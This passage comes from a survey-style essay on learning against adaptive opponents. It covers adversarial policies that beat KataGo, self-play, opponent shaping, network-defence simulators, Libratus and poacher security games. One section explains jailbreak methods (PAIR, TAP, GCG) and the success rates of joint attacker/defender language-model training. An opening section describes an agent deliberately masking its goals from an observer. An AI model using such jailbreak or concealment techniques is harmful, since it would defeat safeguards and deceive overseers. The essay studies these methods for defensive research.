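A learner can reveal less about what it wants by deliberately choosing slightly worse actions. Shopper 1, for example, could buy 3.4 apples and 3.3 loaves on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday. Each basket would then have cost 10.10 dollars on the other day, so the record barely passes the test and reveals little about the shopper's tastes. To do this, the shopper has to buy more of the expensive item than it would like.

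Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The radar first computes its best responses and measures the margin by which its true utility function satisfies the inequalities above. It then searches for responses that reduce this margin by a chosen percentage while giving up as little performance as possible. At a 100% reduction, its true utility lies on the edge of the set that the observer considers possible. The constraint on the margin makes the problem hard, so the algorithm may find only a locally best solution.

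If the observer's measurements are noisy, the radar instead maximizes the chance that a statistical test wrongly classifies it as not optimizing, with a limit on its performance loss. In Pattanayak and colleagues' simulations, the radar largely hid its strategy with only small losses in performance.

Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't know about the masking. An observer that did know could find a record suspicious just because it barely passes the test. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the full game, in which each side anticipates the other, to future work.

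A masked radar also has an easier task than a learner, because it already knows its own utility function and can calculate what each response is worth without trying it. SPAR does cover trials, but it assumes that the opponent sees every strategy the learner tries, and it hides only the moment when testing ends. Neither method lets a learner explore unnoticed. Hiding conflicts with exploring, because the shopper hides by buying nearly the same basket every day, while a learner that doesn't yet know what it likes has to buy different ones.

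## Experiments in simulated games and computer networks

Exploring in front of an opponent reveals information, so most designers let their learner explore in a simulated copy of the game and the opponent. They reset the simulation millions of times, then deploy the finished policy without further learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this approach "train-then-fix". It produced the backgammon program TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

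A frozen policy is a fixed opponent, and anyone with a copy can practise against it with as many resets as they like.

### Attacks on frozen policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that such an attack can require little training. They froze the policy of a simulated humanoid robot that had learned simple contests by self-play, then trained a new opponent against it for less than 3% as many steps as the frozen policy had needed. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. A runner that couldn't see the blocker's position nearly always got past it, so the blocker was winning through its effect on what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it.

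These robots were not very good at their contests, and a stronger policy might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against a frozen copy and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's neural network. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

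Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search by tricking it into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that it failed to protect until too late. The new attacker won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Even with ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of games. Training this attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned the ring strategy and beaten several superhuman programs with it.

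KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the blind spot. The table shows how new attackers did against each frozen system.

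| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attack it was built for. The original attacker never beat the KataGo that had practised on ring positions, but after further training with 8% of the compute used for the defence, its win rate rose back to 92%. In the nine-round experiment, the defender soon beat each new attacker more than 95% of the time and kept beating the old ones. A new attacker, trained from an early version of the original with less than 5% of the defender's compute, still found another variant of the ring. These variants look alike to a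 human, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them.

No Go program appears to have passed this test since. Newer experiments have found similar weaknesses in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained exploiters against frozen policies for the fighting game Street Fighter. A policy from two learners that had trained against each other lost 96% of its games on one side of the screen and 91% on the other. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a policy trained with random disturbances landed much less precisely against an adversary limited to disturbances of the same size. Retraining against the adversary restored the precision. The adversary did more harm because it looked for the worst order of disturbances, which rarely occurs at random.

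### Choosing whom to train against

Self-play is a likely cause of these blind spots, because a learner that plays only copies of itself never encounters moves it wouldn't make. One remedy is to train against older versions of the learner as well. Another is to keep a population of opponents and add new ones that exploit the current policy, as league training and PSRO (policy-space response oracles) do.

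Experimental results are mixed on whether training against a population of opponents makes policies harder to exploit. In Street Fighter, league training and PSRO did so, although all the policies remained exploitable. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports that its new version of PSRO had the lowest exploitability of the methods compared in small card and dice games. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote software that calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from a policy in five large games. But over more than 7,000 training runs, they found that methods based on past opponents, populations or regret minimization did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected.

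*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares opponents for training a learner in a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. The learner used PPO, the most common policy-gradient method. The table shows how often it beat three simple programs after training. A player as strong as its opponents would win 25% of games.

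| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a greedy program | Against the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version of itself | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Older versions of itself | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The best program only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Self-play prepared the learner better for the best program than training against that program did. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, while playing older versions wastes time on mistakes the learner has stopped making. The gap between current and older versions is small, however. Each figure comes from 1,000 games and a single training run, and chance alone would produce a gap of 2.9 points between two equal players about one time in five. Current self-play also did better with a second learning method, but none of the test programs was trying to exploit the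 learner. Keeping the policy somewhat random mattered more than the choice of opponent. A bonus for randomness raised the win rate against the best program from 37.1% to 43.5%.

Self-play can also make a learner forget. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained one drone to keep another in view and the other to escape. They tested the pursuer against a frozen copy of the evader from the 10,000th training update. At that update, the pursuer kept this evader in view 73% and 71% of the time in two separate runs. After about 30,000 updates, the pursuer had specialized in its current opponent, keeping the latest evader in view 91% and 79% of the time but the frozen copy only 54% and 43%.

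With equal training, self-play still gave the best average results against learned opponents. Against a simple scripted pursuer, however, self-play evaders were in view 12% of the time, compared with 6% for evaders trained against a random mix of older pursuers and 5% for those trained most often against their toughest older opponents. Training against older opponents therefore seems to preserve skills that the current opponent no longer tests. This matters more if the real opponent will look for skills the agent has forgotten, which an attacker has every reason to do.

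### Training an attacker and a defender together

When the attacker's options are hard to list, the designer can train an attacker alongside the defender, but the two don't always end up evenly matched. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), the adversary falsified the sensor readings of a wind farm's controller. Self-play produced the strongest adversary, but it dominated the controller by the end of training. Under a different training scheme, the controller forgot how to run the farm with accurate sensor readings.

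In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), researchers at Meta trained two language models together. An attacker learns to write requests that get harmful answers, and a defender learns to refuse them while still answering ordinary requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. PAIR and TAP use another language model to reword a request until the target model complies. GCG uses access to the target model's internals to find a string of characters that makes it comply. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

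| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Meta's joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Meta's own attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

The gains against readable attacks are large, and these attacks adapt to the model they target. Against GCG, which produces text unlike anything the attacker model wrote in training, Meta's defender was no better than the earlier method. Defences in Go also held best against attacks like those in training. None of the four attackers continued training against the finished defender, and in Go every defence failed against attackers that did.

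### Opponents that change during play

A frozen policy can still adapt if it is given notes from earlier games. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) paired a frozen language model with a second model, MemoPilot, which reads the record of each game and updates a short memo for the next one. The memo contains a guess about the opponent's strategy, a confidence level for that guess, and advice on what to do. Cai and colleagues trained MemoPilot by reinforcement learning on three-game matches, in which it could revise its guess between games.

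Training relied heavily on replay. For each opponent, MemoPilot tried several memos in parallel from the same situation, and in poker even with the same cards. It learned from the memos that led to better results in the next game. Only the tests took place in one continuous series of games.

The next table shows average scores over five games. In rock-paper-scissors, the score is the number of rounds won minus the number lost in a six-round game. In poker, it is the number of chips won.

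| Experience before the five games | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memo | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| None | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against a different opponent | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

In poker, five games against a different opponent helped about four-fifths as much as five games against the actual opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, games against a different opponent hurt performance, probably because there is nothing to learn except the opponent's habits, whereas much of what works in poker works against many players. The same language model played the part of every opponent, following different instructions, so the poker opponents may have shared weaknesses that real players wouldn't.

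In poker, MemoPilot's score fell when its opponent changed more often, from 2.03 against a single opponent to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. It fell to 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own memo. These scores are still far above the −1.36 of a player without a memo. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to a trade-off. MemoPilot waits for evidence before changing its advice, so that one unlucky game doesn't distort the advice, but this means the advice is wrong when an opponent deliberately reverses its behaviour.

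*AlphaExploitem* (2026) similarly trains a poker agent to exploit weak players and gives it a record of earlier hands as part of its input. The training opponents include flawed players that never adapt and frozen past versions of the agent, which react to the record. None of these opponents pretends to be weak and then switches strategy.

An attacker may also remove some of the learner's actions. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, let an adversary remove some of a poker player's legal moves in situations of its choice. In the largest game, with 5,531 situations, the player's average result per hand fell from −0.09 to −3.00. Removing moves at random lowered it only to −0.63. In a simplified network defence, the equivalent would be an attacker that disables the isolation tool just when the defender needs it. Always losing the same move does less harm because the learner can work around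 it. In a grid pursuit game, the prey did as well as before when it could never move up, but did badly when the adversary chose which move to block in each position.

Kujur also found that players did not recover when they kept training under the same restrictions. This is weak evidence about their ability to learn, because even the best possible play under those restrictions may be nearly as bad.

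### Influencing how the opponent learns

If the opponent learns too, a learner can try to influence what it learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. The method that started this line of work is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). An ordinary learner asks which change to its policy would help against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA learner asks which change would help once the opponent has taken its next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the two players' values, LOLA improves

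V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂),

where η is the size of the opponent's step.

Suppose a shop earns 1 for every unit of its customers' trust and pays 0.3 for every unit of service. Each month, trust moves halfway towards the level of service the customers got. A learner that treats trust as fixed considers only the cost of service, so it cuts service to zero. A LOLA learner calculates that another unit of service costs 0.3 and raises next month's trust by 0.5, which earns 0.5, so it improves the service.

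In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while two LOLA learners often learn something like tit-for-tat. But LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it needs to know how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with a method called M-FOS. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as a game in which each move is a policy for a whole episode and the opponent updates between moves. M-FOS learned on its own to extort an ordinary learner by rewarding cooperation just enough for the opponent to accept an unfavorable outcome. When two M-FOS learners met, they cooperated. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method so that it works in longer and more complicated games.

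M-FOS needs more access than almost any other method here. It has to watch the opponent learn from the beginning many times, so each training run must restore the opponent's original, untrained state. This is easy when the opponent is a learning algorithm in a simulator. A real attacker would learn only once, and the shaper would have to rely on its simulated opponents having learned in a similar way. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger to a learner whose algorithm is public than of what a defender could do to a live attacker.

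### Robots without resets

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark in which simulated robots practise without an opponent for 100,000 steps or more between resets, instead of a few hundred. The usual substitute for a reset is a second policy that undoes the work of the first. For example, one policy closes a door and the other opens it again, so that the robot can keep practising.

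On easier tasks like this one, such pairs of policies did about as well as a learner with ordinary resets, while learners with neither resets nor a second policy mostly failed. On a harder task, where a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole, the learner with ordinary resets succeeded and the others almost never did. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, improved on these methods by training the second policy to return the robot to situations from a few human demonstrations, which are good places to practise from.

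A robot that learns to open a door can learn a second policy that closes it, because opening the door doesn't change how it behaves on the next attempt. A network defender has no equivalent policy, because a live attacker remembers earlier encounters.

### Simulated network defence

Most research on automatic network defence takes place in simulators. The best known is CybORG, which the public CAGE challenges use. The defender can, for example, isolate a machine, restart it or set up a decoy, and the attackers usually follow scripts. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022) trained one specialist against an attacker that knew the network's layout and another against an attacker that had to explore it, with a controller to choose between them. This works well as long as the real attacker resembles one of the two.

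The simulator is another weak point. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a success rate of only 66% when CybORG policies were moved from the simulator to a network of real machines built to match it. Simulators leave out important features of real networks, such as slow log-ins, actions that only partly work, and ordinary user traffic.

Du and Kiekintveld avoid this gap by training on the real machines. Their test network has eight hosts running real software with known security holes, and scripted users who browse, log in and copy files. Every five seconds the defender sees alerts, many of them caused by these users, but it never sees whether a machine is compromised.

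Real machines are too slow to run the millions of episodes that most algorithms need. An episode lasts about eight minutes, so eight copies of the network running for three days give at most about 4,100 episodes. FOE-Dreamer uses these to learn a model of the network, then trains mostly on episodes generated by that model. It also separates changes caused by the defender from those caused by users, and predicts the attacker's next move. The table shows average losses per episode, which include the damage from attacks and the disruption to users.

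| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Same, without separate user model or attacker prediction | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Rules based on expert practice | 138 | 88 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

The cautious attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the bold one continues if the reward is large enough. The expert rules cut losses from the bold attacker by 69%, but losses from the cautious one by only 22%. A fixed defence can therefore be about three times as effective against one attacker as against another, even though the two differ only in how they react to a suspected decoy.

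FOE-Dreamer did better than the rule-based defense against both scripted attackers. However, Du and Kiekintveld trained and tested it on the same two scripts, and explicitly left out attackers that retrain against the finished defender. To train the part that predicts the attacker's next move, they also used the attacker's true actions, which only a test network can supply. On one real network, collecting the same experience would take 24 days of continuous attacks, with a reset every eight minutes.

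There is therefore little evidence on unfamiliar attackers, and the Go results are probably the best guide to what a determined attacker would achieve. An attacker in a network also has more options than a Go player and usually needs to succeed only once.

### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that a learner should keep learning after deployment if its world is too complicated for it to find the best policy and it still gets a reward signal. Under these conditions, a frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it. They say this happens because the world changes by itself and in response to the learner, people change their goals, and situations arise that nobody foresaw.

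Their main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests code, updates its policy several times a day. In one reported update, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted 28% more of those it made. The ride-hailing company Lyft credits a continuing learner with over $30 million in additional revenue a year. The people these systems interact with mostly want them to work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that benchmarks for continuing learners usually consist of a fixed series of tasks with marked boundaries, whereas other learning agents cause constant change, partly in response to the learner.

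The usual argument for freezing a policy is that designers can test it thoroughly and know what they are deploying. Behdin and colleagues object that the environment changes, so the old tests stop applying. The Go experiments suggest a stronger objection, because KataGo's weakness was there all along, even though it had played an enormous number of games. Tests cover only the opponents the tester thinks of, and freezing the policy gives everyone else unlimited time to find one the tester missed.

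But the argument for continuing to learn also has a gap, because Behdin and colleagues limit it to reward signals that the learner can trust, and an opponent can often control the signal. An attacker that stays quiet whenever the defender is lenient teaches the defender to be lenient. In the test network, the defender couldn't see whether a machine was compromised, so outside the laboratory it would have no reliable reward to learn from. In the drone experiments, continued training made the pursuers worse against an opponent they had already learned to follow. The theory of no-regret learners also shows that an opponent that knows the learning rule may be able to steer the learner.

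Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. A defender that keeps learning could therefore make new attacks take a lot of compute to find, if it can tolerate losing some games to each one before it adapts. Those losses matter little in Go, but this is a poor plan for a network where the first breach is permanent. Because each side was frozen while the other trained, the experiment doesn't show what happens when both adapt at once in a single unbroken run. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update during play, but don't test them.

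Some systems compromise by freezing the policy's parameters while still letting its behaviour change. MemoPilot does this with its memo. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) trains a controller that chooses from a library of frozen policies based on the history of play, either by guessing the opponent's type or by learning directly which choice works best. A designer can test every policy in the library before deployment, which addresses most of the concerns about letting a system rewrite itself. However, the controller can still be misled about which opponent it is facing, and if a new attack beats every policy in the library, it has nothing better to switch to.

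## Tests against people and in deployed systems

The opponents in those simulations were programs, so researchers could copy, freeze or restart them. People remember earlier rounds and talk to one another, and researchers can't reset them. Researchers have tested strategies against professional poker players, volunteers who played the role of poachers for small sums, and real poachers in Uganda and Cambodia. Researchers can control and observe less as the tests get closer to real attackers.

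### Libratus

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four professionals. In this two-player form of poker, players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The organizers guaranteed each professional $20,000 and divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand). It also beat each of the four professionals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the total as $1,766,250 in chips, or about $15 a hand. The same laboratory's earlier program, Claudico, had lost to professionals in 2015. According to Communications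 of the ACM, the team scrapped it and started again.

Before the match, Libratus prepared most of its strategy for the early betting rounds. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to visit even once, so the program practised by playing against itself on a smaller version that treated similar bets and similar hands as the same. It kept a regret for every action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the program's usual mix of actions, and chose actions with higher regret more often. In each simulated hand, one side tried every available action from the same position, which is replay in the strict sense. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the *blueprint*.

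In the later betting rounds, Libratus computed a finer strategy during play. When earlier programs did this, they assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, which an opponent can exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method, which tries to leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent holds. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win against each method in three simplified forms of poker, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

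| Method for the last betting round | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the blueprint | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Recompute, assuming the opponent followed the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Recompute safely | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The assumption about the opponent helped greatly in the first game but made the program almost ten times as exploitable in the second. Brown and Sandholm still let Libratus use it once per hand, when play first reached the third betting round.

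Libratus still had a weakness in the first two rounds. If its blueprint covered bets of $100 and $200 and a professional bet $150, it had to treat the bet as one of the sizes in the blueprint. A player who found a size where this went badly could use it repeatedly. So every night the program chose three opening-round bet sizes, based on how often its opponents had used them that day and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight and, by morning, added those that had come close enough to a stable solution. Over 19 nights, this allowed at most 57 additions.

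These repairs used the opponents' behaviour only to decide where to look for weaknesses. Most of the responses assumed an opponent who plays well, so they work against anyone who makes that bet. Brown and Sandholm did not model the professionals because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable too. A model of a player's habits also goes out of date when the habits change, whereas a weakness in the blueprint remains even if that player stops attacking it. Some repairs were a partial exception, because they assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size. Libratus used those only where the opponent did choose it most of the time.

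Once Libratus started recomputing in each hand, it also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%. This made it harder to study, because the professionals never faced quite the same bets twice.

The match is strong evidence that a strategy computed with unlimited replay can hold up for 20 days against experts who adapt. It is much weaker evidence that the nightly repairs helped, because nobody played a second match without them. Brown and Sandholm tested other parts separately, against their own 2016 program. The raw blueprint lost to it by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With the recomputation added, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. The 2016 program didn't look for weaknesses in its opponent, so these tests could not have measured how much the repairs helped.

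The four professionals who played Libratus had no copy of it to practise against. The programs that found KataGo's blind spots had a copy of KataGo, and some of them trained on a scale no human could match. Four people playing for 20 days may not have been enough to find a comparable weakness in Libratus.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

An equilibrium strategy protects the player but wins little from an opponent's recurring mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) presents a way to win more without giving up that protection. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

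The method applies to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a *value*, the average payoff a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. If the opponent makes a move that does worse than necessary against an equilibrium strategy, the player earns more than the value, and Ganzfried and Sandholm call the extra a *gift*. The player keeps a running total, k, of these gifts and never plays a strategy whose average payoff could fall more than k below the value.

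In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average, whatever the opponent does. A player who uses this safe strategy therefore can't exploit an opponent's habit, however obvious, such as playing scissors half the time.

Suppose the opponent sometimes fails to move in time and forfeits a point. This is a real mistake, so k is 1 after one forfeit. The player may now act on its suspicion about scissors and play rock with certainty, which loses 1 at worst. If the opponent does play scissors, k rises to 2. If the opponent was bluffing and plays paper, k falls to 0 and the player returns to the equal mix, having lost only the point it gained from the forfeit.

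The update to k does not depend on which move the player drew from its mixed strategy. After each round, the player adds to k the average payoff of that strategy against the opponent's move, minus the value of the game. If the player is using the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors and happens to beat scissors with rock, k stays the same.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in how they use this total, k. The most aggressive plays whichever strategy does best against its model of the opponent while risking no more than k. A second plays equilibrium strategies until k is large enough to cover the risk of an unrestricted best response, and returns to them when it no longer is. The third waits until k is large enough to exploit the opponent fully for the rest of the match.

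This works well against opponents who pretend to be weak. The poacher who disguised himself as another type could profit from the ranger's misplaced trust, but in a safe scheme the opponent has to make real mistakes to earn that trust, and the player never risks more than it has gained from them.

To provide this guarantee, all three algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts against the worst result that the player's own approximate strategy could suffer, instead of against the value of the game. The algorithms then work with any starting strategy, but the guaranteed minimum result is lower.

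Hidden cards are another difficulty, because a poker player who folds doesn't show a hand, so the other side can't tell whether the fold was a mistake. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) works out how much of this hidden behaviour a player can uncover without risking its guaranteed result. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates what a perfect opponent could win against each planned exploit in the full game, and sets a schedule for how much of that risk to accept.

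Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the standard is too strict. Computing a perfect strategy for a large game takes too long, they say, so the strategies used are exploitable anyway. They too warn that existing exploitation methods often fail against deceptive opponents or when the model of the opponent is wrong.

These guarantees are less useful to a network defender than to a poker player. They cover average payoffs, which are little help when a breach is permanent. Attackers and defenders also rarely have exactly opposite interests, so one side's mistake doesn't always benefit the other.

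### Volunteers as poachers

In a *security game*, a defender randomly assigns a few guards to many targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target. Some researchers fit a model of how people choose targets and plan the defense against it, while others plan for the worst case without one. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) compared the two approaches in 11,102 games played by 547 people, and planning against a good enough model did better. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues asked whether this still holds when the same people attack repeatedly.

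Their volunteers, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played poachers hunting hippos in a park of 25 cells. Nine rangers guarded one cell each. The volunteers saw the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a ranger in every cell, but not where the rangers were that day. They played five rounds of about four days each. After each round, the researchers refitted the defender's model to all the attacks so far and deployed a new patrol plan. Between 42 and 49 people started in each group, and an average of 38 finished. They earned an average of $7.60 each.

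Each defence faced a new group of recruits, who had no memory of the earlier defence. This is about as close as anyone can come to resetting a human opponent, but it works only if the groups are alike, and the 20 groups played over a combined 46 weeks.

The basic model gives each cell i a score Sᵢ, a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a ranger, the reward and the penalty. The probability that a person attacks the cell is

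e^(Sᵢ) / (sum of e^(Sⱼ) over all cells j).

When fitted to the first round, this model implied that people were attracted to rangers. A defender following it would always guard the same nine cells and never guard the other 16. The volunteers actually avoided heavily guarded cells but accepted moderate risks. Kar and colleagues fixed the model by allowing for people misjudging probabilities. With one set of fitted values, people in the model treat a 25% chance of meeting a ranger as about 14%, and a 75% chance as about 97%.

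They then compared five defences, four of them with this correction and one with no model at all:

| Defence | How it treats attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | No model, prepares for the worst attack | Steady from the first round |
| P-SUQR | One set of weights for everybody | Large early losses, better than Maximin later |
| P-RSUQR | Prepares for the worst of the fitted models | Early losses, some later gains |
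| P-BSUQR | Separate weights for each attack | Worst overall |
| SHARP | Also adjusts for past success and failure | Best in every round after the first |

All five used the Maximin plan in round one, when there were no data. In round two, every model except SHARP did worse than Maximin. In the park where the animals lived near the edges, P-SUQR scored −5.26, Maximin −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. P-SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its losses in one park, and the other two older models never did. Kar and colleagues attribute the poor results to the kind of data, not the amount. One patrol plan exposes people to only a few combinations of risk and reward, so the model has to extrapolate how they would react to the rest. The defender had the same gap in its data after the year of lenient checks.

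The volunteers also learned. After a successful attack, 75.2% chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52.45% after a failed one. SHARP models this by adjusting each target's score according to past attacks on similar targets. If eight of ten attacks on a type of target succeed, its vulnerability is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and the average vulnerability over past rounds raises or lowers the score of similar targets. For types nobody has seen yet, SHARP uses the five most similar ones. The adjustment has a quarter of its full strength after round one and reaches full strength after round four. In one worked example, the score of a target where every attack had succeeded rose from −0.29 to 0.855, which roughly triples its chance of being attacked relative to a target whose score stays the same.

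Learning probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 75% and 52%. People who picked lightly guarded cells succeeded more often, and they may have preferred such cells all along. The patrol plan also changed between rounds. The follow-up, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), reports new experiments on how much success and failure matter. It also repeats the comparison with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did best. A reinforcement learning model of the attackers, which learned from the results of past attacks, did poorly next to SHARP. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues extended the basic model for crimes of opportunity and found that the extended model beat the original.

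In these experiments the defender modelled its attackers. Kiekintveld and Gonzalez studied the attackers' side, with people playing hackers who tried to work out where a defence had put its decoys. One defence never changed its strategy, one used a fixed game-theoretic solution, and one was a bandit algorithm that adapted. The participants had the most trouble learning against the adaptive one. That is encouraging for defences that keep learning, but these were laboratory participants, and a professional could spend longer on the problem or find out which algorithm the defence runs.

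### Rangers and real poachers

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, is a counterpart to the poaching game used in the field. It learns from past patrol records where poachers are likely to set snares and suggests where rangers should go. Its first version used the model that did worst against Kar and colleagues' volunteers.

In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2018) report two rounds of tests in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area and note that earlier models of poachers had never been tested extensively in the field. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) adds tests in Murchison Falls, also in Uganda, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Wildlife Conservation*, Xu (2022) describes a model for Srepok built on 43,269 patrol observations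 from 2013 to 2018. The model sorted areas into high, medium and low risk, and rangers found more than 1,000 snares.

Tests like these can show whether snares are where the model predicts, by comparing the number found per square kilometre patrolled across the risk groups. They can't show how many snares the rangers missed or whether poaching fell, and a large total doesn't show how many snares the rangers would have found on their usual routes. The people reporting the results also built the system, which is normal in this field but a reason for some caution.

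Lily Xu, one of the researchers behind PAWS, said in AIhub's *Interview with Lily Xu* (2021) that the team had looked for poachers' reactions to patrols in data from two Ugandan parks and found that patrols deter poachers. Deterrence can also push poachers into surrounding areas, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). Xu said there that this may be worth accepting if the protected area holds more animals.

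Both findings come from records of ordinary patrols, so they are less certain than findings from an experiment would be. Rangers tend to go where poaching has been bad, and a bad month is often followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes.

Even a randomized experiment could overstate how much patrols deter poaching. Suppose a park sends extra patrols to a randomly chosen half of its areas. Each half had 100 snares a month, and poachers respond by moving 40 from the patrolled half to the other. The patrolled half then has 60 snares and the other has 140, which looks like a 57% cut, although the park still has 200. To measure deterrence properly, researchers would have to assign extra patrols at random to whole parks, and few projects have enough parks.

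Patrols deter poachers, so a patrol plan should account for how this week's route affects next week's poaching. AIhub reports that Xu's team built a reinforcement learning planner that does this. The planner trains on a model of how poachers react, so it can be only as good as that model. A related method, which Xu lists among the project's tools, plans for a range of possible poachers. It alternates between finding a good patrol policy and finding the conditions under which that policy does worst.

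Bandit methods, also on Xu's list, learn from the patrols. They try different numbers of hours in each area and shift effort towards the areas where an extra hour brings the most reward. This suits parks with few records, but much depends on the choice of reward. If the reward is snares found, a patrol that finds five a month scores higher than one that finds none because it scared off poachers who would have set twenty. The learner would then move the rangers away from the place where they were doing the most good.

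### Commercial and technical systems

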